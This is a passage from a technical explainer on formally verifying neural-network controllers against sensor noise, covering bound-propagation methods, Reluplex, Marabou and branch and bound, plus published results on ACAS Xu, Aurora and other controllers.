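The inner problem has the closed formula given above, so the program only has to search over α. It computes how the bound changes with each slope, moves all slopes a little in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1. In the example, lowering α from 1 to 0.9 raises the bound from −0.03 to −0.02. The search may not find the best slopes, but the bound is valid for whatever slopes it reaches.

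A sign check needs only one of the two bounds: the lower bound if the output at x₀ is positive, or the upper bound if it is negative. Luna has a setting to skip the other bound.

α-CROWN cannot improve the 0.125 in the toy controller, because the only undecided neuron enters through its chord, which has no adjustable slope. In deeper networks, the slopes can also affect the chords indirectly, because better slopes in early layers narrow the ranges [l, u] in later ones. Xu and colleagues found that this can let α-CROWN outperform linear programming, a standard and much slower way to find the best bound for a given set of relaxed neurons. The linear program has to treat the ranges as fixed.

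### What the bounds cost

For a network with m layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³. It takes about four times as long if the number of layers doubles, and about eight times as long if the number of neurons in each layer doubles. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. α-CROWN repeats the calculation each time it adjusts the slopes, which it did 20 times in the Luna experiments.

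These costs are small for controllers. LeCates and Wu tested Luna on problems from an annual competition for verification programs. The 2025 edition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems, of which Luna supports 11. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA, the established implementation of α-CROWN. Average times per problem on ordinary processors were:

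| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Luna | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 1.23 s | 6.77 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 1.41 s | 6.19 s |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 0.47 s | 5.10 s |

The sentence classifiers have as many inputs as Aurora with a history of 10 intervals. Much of the time in the table is start-up, which takes about half a second for Luna and almost five seconds for auto_LiRPA even on a network with a single input. An engineer who wants to check thousands of inputs can avoid repeating the start-up by loading the program once and running all the checks in the same session. Graphics processors speed up the calculation for large networks but did not help here. Luna took 3.94 seconds on the collision-avoidance problems with one.

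The two programs run the same method but do not always return the same bound. Luna's bounds were tighter on average on five of the eleven problem sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. LeCates and Wu attribute the differences on the collision-avoidance networks to the search over α, which can end at different slopes. If the bound is close to zero, the choice of program can decide whether a proof succeeds. Both bounds are valid, so one can use the tighter one.

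### Why a negative lower bound is inconclusive

A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete. Everett therefore lists the possible answers as yes, no and unsure, and the answer is unsure when a bound is on the wrong side of zero.

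The toy controller shows why. Its exact minimum can be worked out by hand for any δ, so we can compare it with the two bounds:

| δ | Smallest output in the box | Interval bound | CROWN bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.125 |
| 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.33 | −0.025 |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.125 |

The CROWN bound is negative both at δ = 0.36, where the sign is fixed, and at δ = 0.4, where the box contains a flip. A negative bound alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the sign can flip, because it may come from the network itself or from the error introduced by replacing the network with lines.

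Proving that the sign can flip requires an actual input whose output is zero or below. One candidate from the calculation is the corner where the linear formula is smallest. For δ = 0.4, this corner is (0.6, 0.1), where the controller's output is −0.05, so the sign does flip. For δ = 0.36, it is (0.64, 0.14), where the output is 0.03, so we still don't know whether the sign can flip. The α,β-CROWN program in the tutorial by Li and colleagues usually searches for a counterexample first, then computes bounds, and splits the box into smaller ones only if neither step gives an answer.

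Each method can prove that the sign stays fixed for noise below its certified radius, which is 0.25 for intervals and 0.35 for CROWN. The true robustness radius is 0.375, so an engineer who relies on a certified radius may reject a robust controller but will not accept one that is not robust.

The table also shows that CROWN is exact up to δ = 0.25, while both neurons are decided, and that its gap from the exact minimum then grows with δ. Beyond 0.25 the second neuron is undecided, and its chord moves further from the ReLU as the interval widens. In large networks, a larger δ also leaves more neurons undecided. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, identify another cause of loose bounds. α-CROWN requires its lines to hold for every combination of hidden values in a rectangle, including those that no input produces.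 Chiu, Zhang and colleagues instead keep the true shape of the layer's values, which in the toy controller would be the diamond. Lines that only have to hold on the diamond can reach the exact minimum of 0.15. Their experiments measure errors by the Euclidean norm, for which rectangles fit especially badly.

For ordinary image classifiers the gap can be large. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds that any method can reach by relaxing each layer separately. The smallest label-changing errors found by a search were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius these bounds certified. The true radius lies between the two. α-CROWN can do slightly better than a linear program built on ranges from a faster method, but it still relaxes neurons one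 at a time, so better slopes alone are unlikely to close a gap of this size.

Luna and similar programs calculate with ordinary floating-point numbers, and LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold only up to rounding errors. These errors make no practical difference to a bound of 0.125, but a bound of 10⁻⁹ should not count as a proof without a separate check of the arithmetic.

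## How is a flip found or ruled out when bounds are inconclusive?

At δ = 0.36, the linear bound on the toy controller is −0.025. Either the box contains a flip or the bound is too loose. To find out which, verification programs negate the property and search for a violation. If the output at x₀ is positive, the negated query is:

- find an x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ and f(x) ≤ 0.

If the output at x₀ is negative, the second condition becomes f(x) ≥ 0. Any x that meets both conditions is a counterexample, and running the network once on x is enough to check it. A proof that no such x exists is a certificate of robustness. Programs report a counterexample as SAT (satisfiable) and a proof that none exists as UNSAT (unsatisfiable). A program may also run out of time before reaching either result.

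### Splitting on the undecided neuron

The toy controller f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 has one undecided neuron at δ = 0.3. The earlier hand calculation treated this neuron as on and as off separately and found minima of 0.15 and 0.9, so the sign holds. This method, called case splitting, works because the cases together cover the whole box and the controller is linear in each. Each minimum is found by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear formula under linear inequalities.

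Repeating the calculation with δ as a variable gives the robustness radius. With the neuron on, the minimum output is 0.75 − 2δ, at the corner (1 − δ, 0.5 − δ). The neuron can be off only when δ ≥ 0.25, and the minimum with it off, 1.5 − 2δ, is always higher. The radius is therefore δ = 0.375, where the output first reaches zero. Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gave the same radius because the output falls at the steepest possible rate all the way to that corner.

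At δ = 0.36, then, the bound was merely too loose, while at δ = 0.4 the box does contain a flip.

### Why the worst case is hard

With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. A ReLU network with the same hidden layer sizes as Aurora, 32 and 16 neurons, could have 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 280 trillion.

A cleverer method might avoid going through them, but probably not for every network. *Reluplex* proves that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false".

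A variant of this argument works for sign flips. Give the controller one reading per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the box of all readings between 0 and 1, centred on 0.5. The output is a sum of penalties:

- Each clause adds ReLU(1 − p − q − r), where p, q and r are the three readings it mentions, or 1 minus the reading if the clause wants that variable to be false. With readings of 0 and 1, this is zero if the clause is satisfied and 1 if it is not.
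- Each variable adds x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

The output is positive at the centre of the box and never negative anywhere. It is zero exactly where every reading is 0 or 1 and the readings together satisfy every clause. Since a zero output counts as a flip, the box contains a flip exactly when the clauses have a solution. A program that settled every sign check quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

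Verification programs can still solve problems of moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems that encode 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables as ReLU networks. Four of the competing programs solved all of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds per problem.

Controllers are also usually far from the worst case, because the range of numbers entering each neuron shrinks with δ. In a small box, fewer of these ranges include zero, so many neurons are settled in advance. If only 10 of Aurora's 48 neurons are left undecided, at most 2^10 = 1,024 cases remain.

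The effect on running time is large. For one input to a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, *Reluplex* reports these times for proving that the advice stays the same:

| δ | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
| 0.01 | 6 s |

Making the box one tenth as wide cut the time by a factor of about 2,400. Fixing one neuron also narrows the ranges of others. In these experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

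### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values that break a constraint. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the number entering the ReLU and one for the number leaving it, and lets them disagree for a while. The search runs as follows:

1. Repair any variable that is outside its bounds, adjusting others so that all the linear equations still hold.
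2. Choose a neuron whose two variables do not match and change one of them to fit.
3. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
4. Stop with a counterexample once everything fits, or with UNSAT once every case has led to a contradiction.

Often no split is necessary. *Reluplex* gives the example of a two-neuron network whose output always equals its input. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. The program sets the output to 0.5, which requires one neuron to pass on 0.5. It raises the number entering that neuron to match, then raises the network's input. After a final adjustment to the other neuron, all the constraints hold, and the answer is the input 0.5.

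Reluplex's late splitting was a big advantage in 2017. On eight simple queries about the collision-avoidance networks, all of which had a solution, Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three within four hours, and the better general-purpose logic solvers solved two each. According to its logs, Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting but otherwise ran out of time.

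*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor to Reluplex. Marabou still splits neurons into on and off cases, but it has a new default search within each case. The search adds up how far all the neurons are from obeying the ReLU rule and tries to reduce the total to zero, which gives a counterexample. If Marabou has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest influence on the total. It also computes CROWN bounds whenever it enters a new case, which often settles whether more neurons are on or off.

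Marabou can divide a query into parts to run on several processors. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has ten or fewer inputs, and otherwise splits on neurons. It would therefore split the input ranges for the Aurora version with 9 inputs, and split on neurons for the one with 30.

### ReLUs as mixed-integer constraints

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one such variable for each undecided ReLU. Let z be the number entering the ReLU, with l ≤ z ≤ u, and let y be the number leaving it. The switch a must be 0 or 1. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

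- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities give y = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth give y = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. Adding the network's weighted sums, the box and f(x) ≤ 0 as constraints turns the negated query into a problem that any mixed-integer solver can handle.

Such solvers begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then allow every point in the triangle between the ReLU and its chord, the same chord that CROWN uses. When minimising the toy controller's output at δ = 0.3, the solver therefore starts with CROWN's bound of 0.125, at the input (0.7, 0.2) with a = 0.5. A neuron is either on or off, so to find the exact minimum, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, which gives the two minima found by hand, 0.9 and 0.15.

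The range from l to u must include every value z can take, or the solver may miss a flip. It should also be narrow, because a wide range enlarges the triangle and loosens the first bound. With l = −10 and u = 10 for the undecided neuron, the toy controller's first bound drops from 0.125 to −2.225. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which applies the encoding to networks for power systems, tightens the ranges with interval arithmetic. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses the same encoding for controllers and explains that tighter ranges shorten the total running time by letting the solver discard cases sooner.

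### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers and α,β-CROWN both rely on a scheme called branch and bound, which computes bounds for each case and splits only the cases that remain open. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give a version for ReLU networks:

1. Compute a lower bound on the output for the whole box.
2. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
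3. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and create two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Repeat this for each new case. The sign is fixed if no case remains open.

If a case has no undecided neurons left and its exact minimum is zero or below, it contains a flip. At δ = 0.36, one split is enough to rule out a flip for the toy controller, because the minimum is positive in both cases: 0.03 with the second neuron on and 0.78 with it off.

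The cases form a tree, and a good bound cuts off a branch long before all its neurons are fixed. For five image classifiers, Ren and colleagues report trees of 163 to 2,535 cases, far below the theoretical maximum. They also found that the bound nearly always rises from one split to the next. Their program therefore fixes several neurons at once and skips the cases in between, which reduced average running time by 17% to 30%.

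Once a neuron is fixed, the bound should use that fact. In the toy controller's off case at δ = 0.3, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Over the whole box, this formula has a minimum of 0.4 at (0.7, 0.2), but the neuron is on there, so that input does not belong to the case. β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list among the core techniques of α,β-CROWN, uses the condition x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 by adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the formula, where β is zero or positive. The added term is never positive in the off case, so the new formula is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1 it becomes 2x₁ − 0.5, whose minimum over the box is 0.9, the exact value for this case. The program searches for good values of β as it does for the slopes α.

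The alternative is to split the box. Smaller boxes give tighter lines and settle more neurons, and on a graphics processor α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of them at once. The choice of reading to split can decide whether this works. At δ = 0.36, x₁ runs from 0.64 to 1.36 and x₂ from 0.14 to 0.86:

- Halving the range of x₁ leaves one half with a CROWN bound of −0.007, so the program has to split again.
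- Halving the range of x₂ gives bounds of 0.03 and about 0.5, which proves the sign.

The simplest rule, splitting the widest range, results in a tie because both ranges are 0.72 wide. Li and colleagues describe a better rule, which multiplies the width of each reading's range by the size of that reading's coefficient in the linear lower bound and splits the reading with the largest product. The coefficients are about 0.58 for x₁ and 1.42 for x₂, so this rule splits x₂.

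Splitting the box suits controllers with few readings. Halving every range once gives 32 boxes for 5 readings but more than a billion for 30. Splitting on n neurons must end after at most 2ⁿ cases, but splitting the box may never end if the output touches zero without going below it, because some small box around that point always stays undecided.

### Searching for a flip with gradients

Finding a flip often takes much less computation than proving that none exists, which usually requires some splitting. The usual method is projected gradient descent, which starts at a point in the box and calculates how the output changes with each reading. It then moves the readings slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to zero, and moves any reading that leaves the box back to the edge. For the toy controller at δ = 0.4, starting at (1, 0.5), the output rises with both readings. Four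 steps that each lower both readings by 0.1 lead to (0.6, 0.1), where the output is −0.05.

The search can get stuck where the gradient is zero. For example, suppose f(x) = 0.1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.9), with x₀ = 0 and δ = 1. The output is zero or negative from x = 0.95 upwards, but it is constant below x = 0.9, so a search that starts there does not move. Programs therefore start from many points at once. A random starting point has only a 5% chance of lying on the sloping part, but a hundred will almost certainly include one that does. Such regions can be far harder to hit when there are many sensor readings. α,β-CROWN repeats the search inside the smaller boxes during branch and bound, where a flip may be easier to find.

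Splitting matters much more for proving that no flip exists than for finding one, based on results from the 2026 competition. One entry, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic program that runs a gradient search, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. On the main set of problems, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

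However, a failed gradient search does not rule out a flip. In another test set of 60 problems, the designers made some counterexamples hard for gradient search to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple found none.

### Finding the radius with fewer checks

Each check covers only one δ, so finding the robustness radius takes several. Bisecting on δ keeps the number of checks low, but those close to the radius tend to be the slowest, because the smallest output is then close to zero and only very tight bounds can determine its sign.

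A counterexample can make some of these checks unnecessary. Because the output is continuous, it must reach zero somewhere on the straight line from x₀ to the flip, and the distance to that point is an upper limit on the radius. In the toy controller, the output falls linearly from 0.75 at (1, 0.5) to −0.05 at (0.6, 0.1), so it reaches zero 0.75/0.8 of the way along, at a distance of 0.375. In this case, that distance is the exact radius, which a proof for a slightly smaller δ would confirm.

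A mixed-integer solver can also look for the radius directly by treating δ as a variable and finding the smallest δ for which some x has f(x) ≤ 0. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* uses a problem of this kind to compute the largest region in which a classification stays the same. But l and u must be valid for the largest δ considered, which makes the first bounds looser.

Combining earlier answers saves more work when there are several kinds of error. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* to check an Airbus prototype with about 8,000 ReLUs, which sorts small greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. They combined five levels of noise, which can change each pixel separately, with six levels of brightness, which shifts all pixels by the same amount, for a total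 of 30 checks per image.

A flip found at one level is still available at every higher level, and a proof at one level covers every lower one. The program therefore starts with the most noise and the least brightness change:

- If it finds a flip, every larger brightness change at this noise level also allows one, so it moves to the next lower noise level.
- If it proves robustness, every lower noise level at this brightness is also safe, so it moves to the next higher brightness level.

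If no check times out, this path through the grid takes at most ten checks instead of 30. Elboher and colleagues ran 13,231 checks and deduced the other 59% of the results. When they tested contrast alone, at nine levels, halving took about 3.4 checks per image and saved 62% of the checks. Time was still a problem for the combined checks, and the limit for a single check was more than six hours. The analysis finished for 1,097 of the 1,145 images.

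The brightness check is also useful for controllers. Elboher and colleagues add an input to the network that shifts every pixel by the same unknown amount. An engineer can describe a shared sensor error in the same way, for example when several thermometers depend on one reference voltage. The check then excludes cases where that voltage makes one thermometer read too high and another too low.

### What current solvers can handle

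The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8.

Some of the problem sets involve control or have a similar number of inputs:

| Problem set | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
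|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| Certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 4 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| Image classifiers trained for robustness | 3,072 or more | 60 | 38 | 11 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks. For one property, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks and exceeded the time limit on four more. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems in a set that includes this property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Better hardware accounts for part of the difference.

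The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these problems allow changes to only a few pixels. The much smaller image classifiers in the last row of the table were harder. Their designer deliberately chose difficult problems, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 in runs of 1,000 seconds.

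The sentence classifiers have 30 inputs, the same as Aurora, and 128 ReLUs, compared with Aurora's 48 hidden neurons. α,β-CROWN settled every one of those problems with a limit of 20 seconds each. For a ReLU controller of Aurora's size, an engineer can therefore expect either a proof or a flip at almost every input, even when the initial bound is inconclusive.

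## What have such checks found in real controllers?

Few published studies check whether small sensor errors can reverse the sign of a controller's output. Most check something similar, such as whether the errors can change which action the controller picks or shift its output by more than a set amount. A 2026 study of Aurora comes closest, because it looks for reversals between speeding up and slowing down. The oldest results are about aircraft.

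### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for unmanned aircraft in 2017. It gives one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, clear of conflict, weak right or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° per second and a strong turn by 3°. Clear of conflict means the aircraft can stay on course.

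An earlier design stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* tests a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together take less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The network computes a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

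For the robustness test, the researchers took one of these networks, five arbitrary inputs and five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1:

| Input | Largest δ with a proof that the advice is fixed | Smallest δ with a change of advice | Time for all five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 s |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 7,400 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 s |
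| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 20,462 s |

The 25 checks took about nine hours in total, and some were unnecessary. At input 1, Reluplex found a change of advice for δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds. That counterexample also lies in the boxes for 0.075 and 0.1, but separate searches of those boxes took another 374 seconds.

These results concern the choice of advisory, which can change without changing sign. If we write the advisories as turn rates of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3, a switch from weak right to strong right keeps the same sign. At inputs 2, 3 and 5, the advisory stayed fixed, so the direction did too. At inputs 1 and 4, the direction may not have reversed, because the published table doesn't show which advisory replaced the original. A check for reversals would look only for advisories on the opposite side, plus clear of conflict if a turn rate of zero counts as a flip. The direction can therefore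 be robust at a larger δ than the advisory.

*Reluplex* also reports checks on the direction of the advice over whole regions of inputs. For one network, the program proved in 5.4 hours that the advice is always strong right when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another, the advice after a weak left turn with a large vertical separation was expected to be either weak left again or clear of conflict. After 11 hours the program found an input that broke this rule. The lookup table gave different advice from the network for that input, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

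A counterexample can reflect acceptable behaviour. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away.

### How much the scores can change

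Katz and colleagues ran a second test on one of the ACAS Xu networks, again at five arbitrary inputs. They allowed each reading to change by up to 0.018 and checked whether any of the five scores could change by ε or more. The times are for a single machine:

| Input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violated, 5 s | violated, 7,548 s | proved, 38,161 s |
| 2 | proved, 1,272 s | proved, 989 s | proved, 747 s |
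| 3 | proved, 460 s | proved, 480 s | proved, 400 s |
| 4 | violated, 17 s | proved, 774 s | proved, 512 s |
| 5 | proved, 1,479 s | proved, 1,115 s | proved, 934 s |

At input 1, the largest possible change in a score is between 0.02 and 0.03. The checks at ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.03 were by far the slowest. The proof for ε = 0.03 took more than ten hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five. Five machines found the violation at ε = 0.02 almost ten times as fast as one, probably because the search can stop as soon as any machine finds a counterexample.

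Inputs 1 and 4 are weak in both tests, which suggests that the researchers used the same five inputs, although they do not say so. If they did, no error up to 0.025 can change the advice at input 1, but an error of 0.018 can change a score by 0.02 or more. An engineer who looked only at the scores might reject a decision that is stable.

Current programs are much faster. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, solved every ACAS Xu problem there within the limit of 116 seconds each. Those problems check safety properties over whole regions. The 2017 robustness checks cover smaller boxes, which usually leave fewer neurons undecided, so these checks should be no harder. Even at 116 seconds each, the 25 checks from the first test would take about 48 minutes instead of nine hours.

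### Reversals of direction in Aurora

The ACAS Xu robustness tests cover one input at a time. The same researchers also proposed a global version, in which the solver takes two copies of the network and compares all pairs of nearby inputs. In 2017 this worked only for networks with a few dozen neurons. Zangooei and colleagues developed diffRL, a framework that applies the idea to larger controllers, and used it to test three controllers for computer networking. One was Aurora, whose output raises a computer's sending rate when positive and lowers it when negative.

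Their version of Aurora has 9 inputs, which are three measurements from each of the last three intervals, and three layers of 128 neurons. One copy of the network receives x and the other receives x + s, where every entry of s lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The solver may choose both x and s. It looks for a pair in which the direction clearly reverses:

- f(x) ≥ μ and f(x + s) ≤ −μ, or
- f(x) ≤ −μ and f(x + s) ≥ μ.

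The threshold μ is 0.25. With Jay and colleagues' scaling factor for Aurora, an output of 0.25 raises the sending rate by about 0.6%, and −0.25 lowers it by about as much. The permitted error is realistic if the neural network receives the measurements without further scaling. On a link with a delay of 100 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in the latency ratio corresponds to 1 millisecond, which is about the amount of noise in Jay and colleagues' emulated network.

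Zangooei and colleagues ran each check with three solvers and a limit of ten minutes. In one set of checks, x could be anywhere in the full range of each input. In the other, x had to lie in the middle 70% of each range. The results were:

| Part of each input's range | Mixed-integer solver | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | no reversal | no reversal | no reversal |
| 100% | reversal found | no answer | no answer |

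The results at full range don't contradict each other, because two of the solvers simply ran out of time.

Two stricter checks gave the same results. One allowed only the fraction of acknowledged packets to rise, a sign of a healthy link, and the other allowed only the latency ratio to fall, which suggests shorter queues. Neither change should make Aurora switch from speeding up to slowing down, but at full range the mixed-integer solver found inputs in both checks where it does. These reversals are worse than those caused by arbitrary noise, because Aurora slows down when network conditions seem to be improving.

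### What the Aurora result covers

Unlike a certificate for one input, a proof that no pair in the region reverses covers the whole region, so an engineer does not have to decide which inputs to check. But the threshold makes the property weaker at each input. A drop from 3 to −0.2 does not count as a reversal, because the second output is still above −0.25. The proof for the middle 70% therefore does not show that the sign is 0.01-locally robust at any particular input.

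The check needs a threshold if the region contains outputs of both signs. A continuous output must pass through zero between them, and near that point there are always inputs arbitrarily close together whose outputs have opposite signs. A strict sign check of all pairs would therefore fail for any such controller. With the threshold, a reversal means that the output changes by at least 0.5 while no reading changes by more than 0.01, so the network is steep, with a Lipschitz constant of at least 50.

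With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each input's range makes up only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the volume of the full region. Volume is a poor measure of how often a sender meets such inputs, but the part left out may include ordinary conditions. On an uncrowded link without losses, the latency ratio is close to 1, its lowest possible value, and almost every packet is acknowledged. If the ranges in the study end at these natural limits, this common situation lies at the edge of the region, outside the part for which all three solvers found a proof.

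The reversal at full range is harder to interpret, because some combinations of nine readings are unlikely on any real link and Zangooei and colleagues do not describe the inputs that produce it. They suggest narrowing the ranges and repeating the check if a counterexample turns out to be unrealistic. Until somebody does this for Aurora, the result shows that the network's output can reverse, but not that a sender would encounter the reversal in use.

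### How likely is a reversal when the command is random?

This version of Aurora adds normally distributed randomness to its output, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Zangooei and colleagues chose μ = σ/2 and state that the direction then has about a 40% chance of changing, but their formula gives a higher value.

In the borderline case, the outputs are 0.25 and −0.25. The first draw is positive with probability Φ(μ/σ) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The second draw is negative with the same probability. If the draws are independent, the probability of both is 0.69² ≈ 0.48. For both to occur with 40% probability, μ would have to be about 0.17.

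The discrepancy does not affect the solvers' results, which depend only on μ. Even if the output stays at 0.25, two draws come out positive and then negative about 21% of the time. The reversal raises the chance of this change from speeding up to slowing down to 48%, a little more than double. If the sender uses the mean instead of a draw, the direction reverses every time.

### Large jumps in controllers that pick from a list

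The other two controllers in the study choose from a list of numbers, so the checks test whether the chosen number changes and by how much. CMARS divides a mobile network's capacity among groups of users with similar needs, picking how many blocks of radio capacity to assign to each group. Its 19 inputs are all scaled to between 0 and 1.

In a version with 30 units of capacity, Zangooei and colleagues found an input where errors of at most 0.001, a tenth of what their check allowed, raise the allocation from 3 units to 29. This jump is more than 80% of the available capacity. At this input, traffic is light, few devices are active and there have been no recent violations of the service agreement, so most of the extra capacity would be wasted. The jump could do more harm if someone triggered it deliberately to take capacity away from other users.

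CMARS can jump like this even if its network is not steep, because it picks the action with the highest score. If the scores for 3 and 29 units are almost equal, a tiny error can reverse their order. Aurora cannot jump in this way because its output is continuous. But steepness can be a problem for CMARS too. In a version with 15 units, a permitted error moved the choice from 9 units to 1, and the score for 9 units fell from 0.705 to −0.018. No input changed by more than 0.01, so this score has a Lipschitz constant of at least 72.

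The version of CMARS with 15 units and three hidden layers had considerably more robustness violations than the one with two hidden layers. It was also harder to check, and Marabou found up to 30% more violations in it than the mixed-integer solver did. For the two-layer versions, only the mixed-integer solver answered every query.

For Pensieve, the controller that picks one of six video bitrates, the researchers looked for small errors that move the choice by at least three levels. They answered most queries when the inputs covered 60% or 80% of their ranges, and most of the answers were proofs. At full range, many queries timed out. The researchers also checked whether a rise in bandwidth could lower the bitrate. In that check, a version with about 27,000 parameters had about 45% fewer unanswered queries than one with 103,000, though the two earned nearly the same reward in training.

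They repeated that bandwidth check at several stages of training. Violations became rarer with more training, but some queries that had been proved safe later became unsafe. A certificate therefore applies only to the exact weights the solver checked, and even brief further training requires a new check.

### A parking agent with noisy lidar

Studies can also use verification programs without proving robustness. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, used Marabou on a controller that parks a simulated car. The controller has more than 300 inputs, made up of distances from 61 laser beams and some signals from the car, each taken at five successive moments. Its outputs set the throttle, brake, steering and reverse gear. In simulation, it parked successfully in 96% of attempts.

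The researchers took one moment from each of three successful runs and defined two dangerous commands for each. With a car on each side of the parking space, for example, the dangerous commands were a hard left turn and a hard right turn, both with at least 90% throttle. A hard turn meant at least 75% of the 35° maximum steering angle, or about 26°. Without noise, the controller gave none of the six dangerous commands.

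They then added random noise to the laser readings and ran 1,000 trials for each setting. One type of noise followed a normal distribution, and the other replaced some readings with arbitrary values. Between the two parked cars, normally distributed noise led to the dangerous left turn in 11% of cases. In most scenarios, dangerous commands became more common as noise increased, then less common at high noise levels, where the car more often stayed still.

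Bellotti and colleagues consider this a safe response, and suggest that the penalties for collisions during training taught the controller to move only when it is safe. But the car may also stay still by accident, because strong noise often pushes the readings outside the range used in training, where the network's output is largely arbitrary. The experiments do not separate these explanations. In either case, a robustness check of the original command would count a stop caused by noise as a failure, because the command changed.

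Each trial appears to test a single noisy set of readings, so running the network once would give the same answer as Marabou. The results are therefore statistics from random testing, not proofs that cover a perturbation box. Even 1,000 trials without a dangerous command would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of dangerous commands under that kind of noise is below about 0.3%. Bellotti and colleagues leave local robustness and checks over ranges of inputs to future work. Their thresholds apply only to strong commands, so a change from a gentle right turn to a gentle left turn would pass.

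### Steering from camera images

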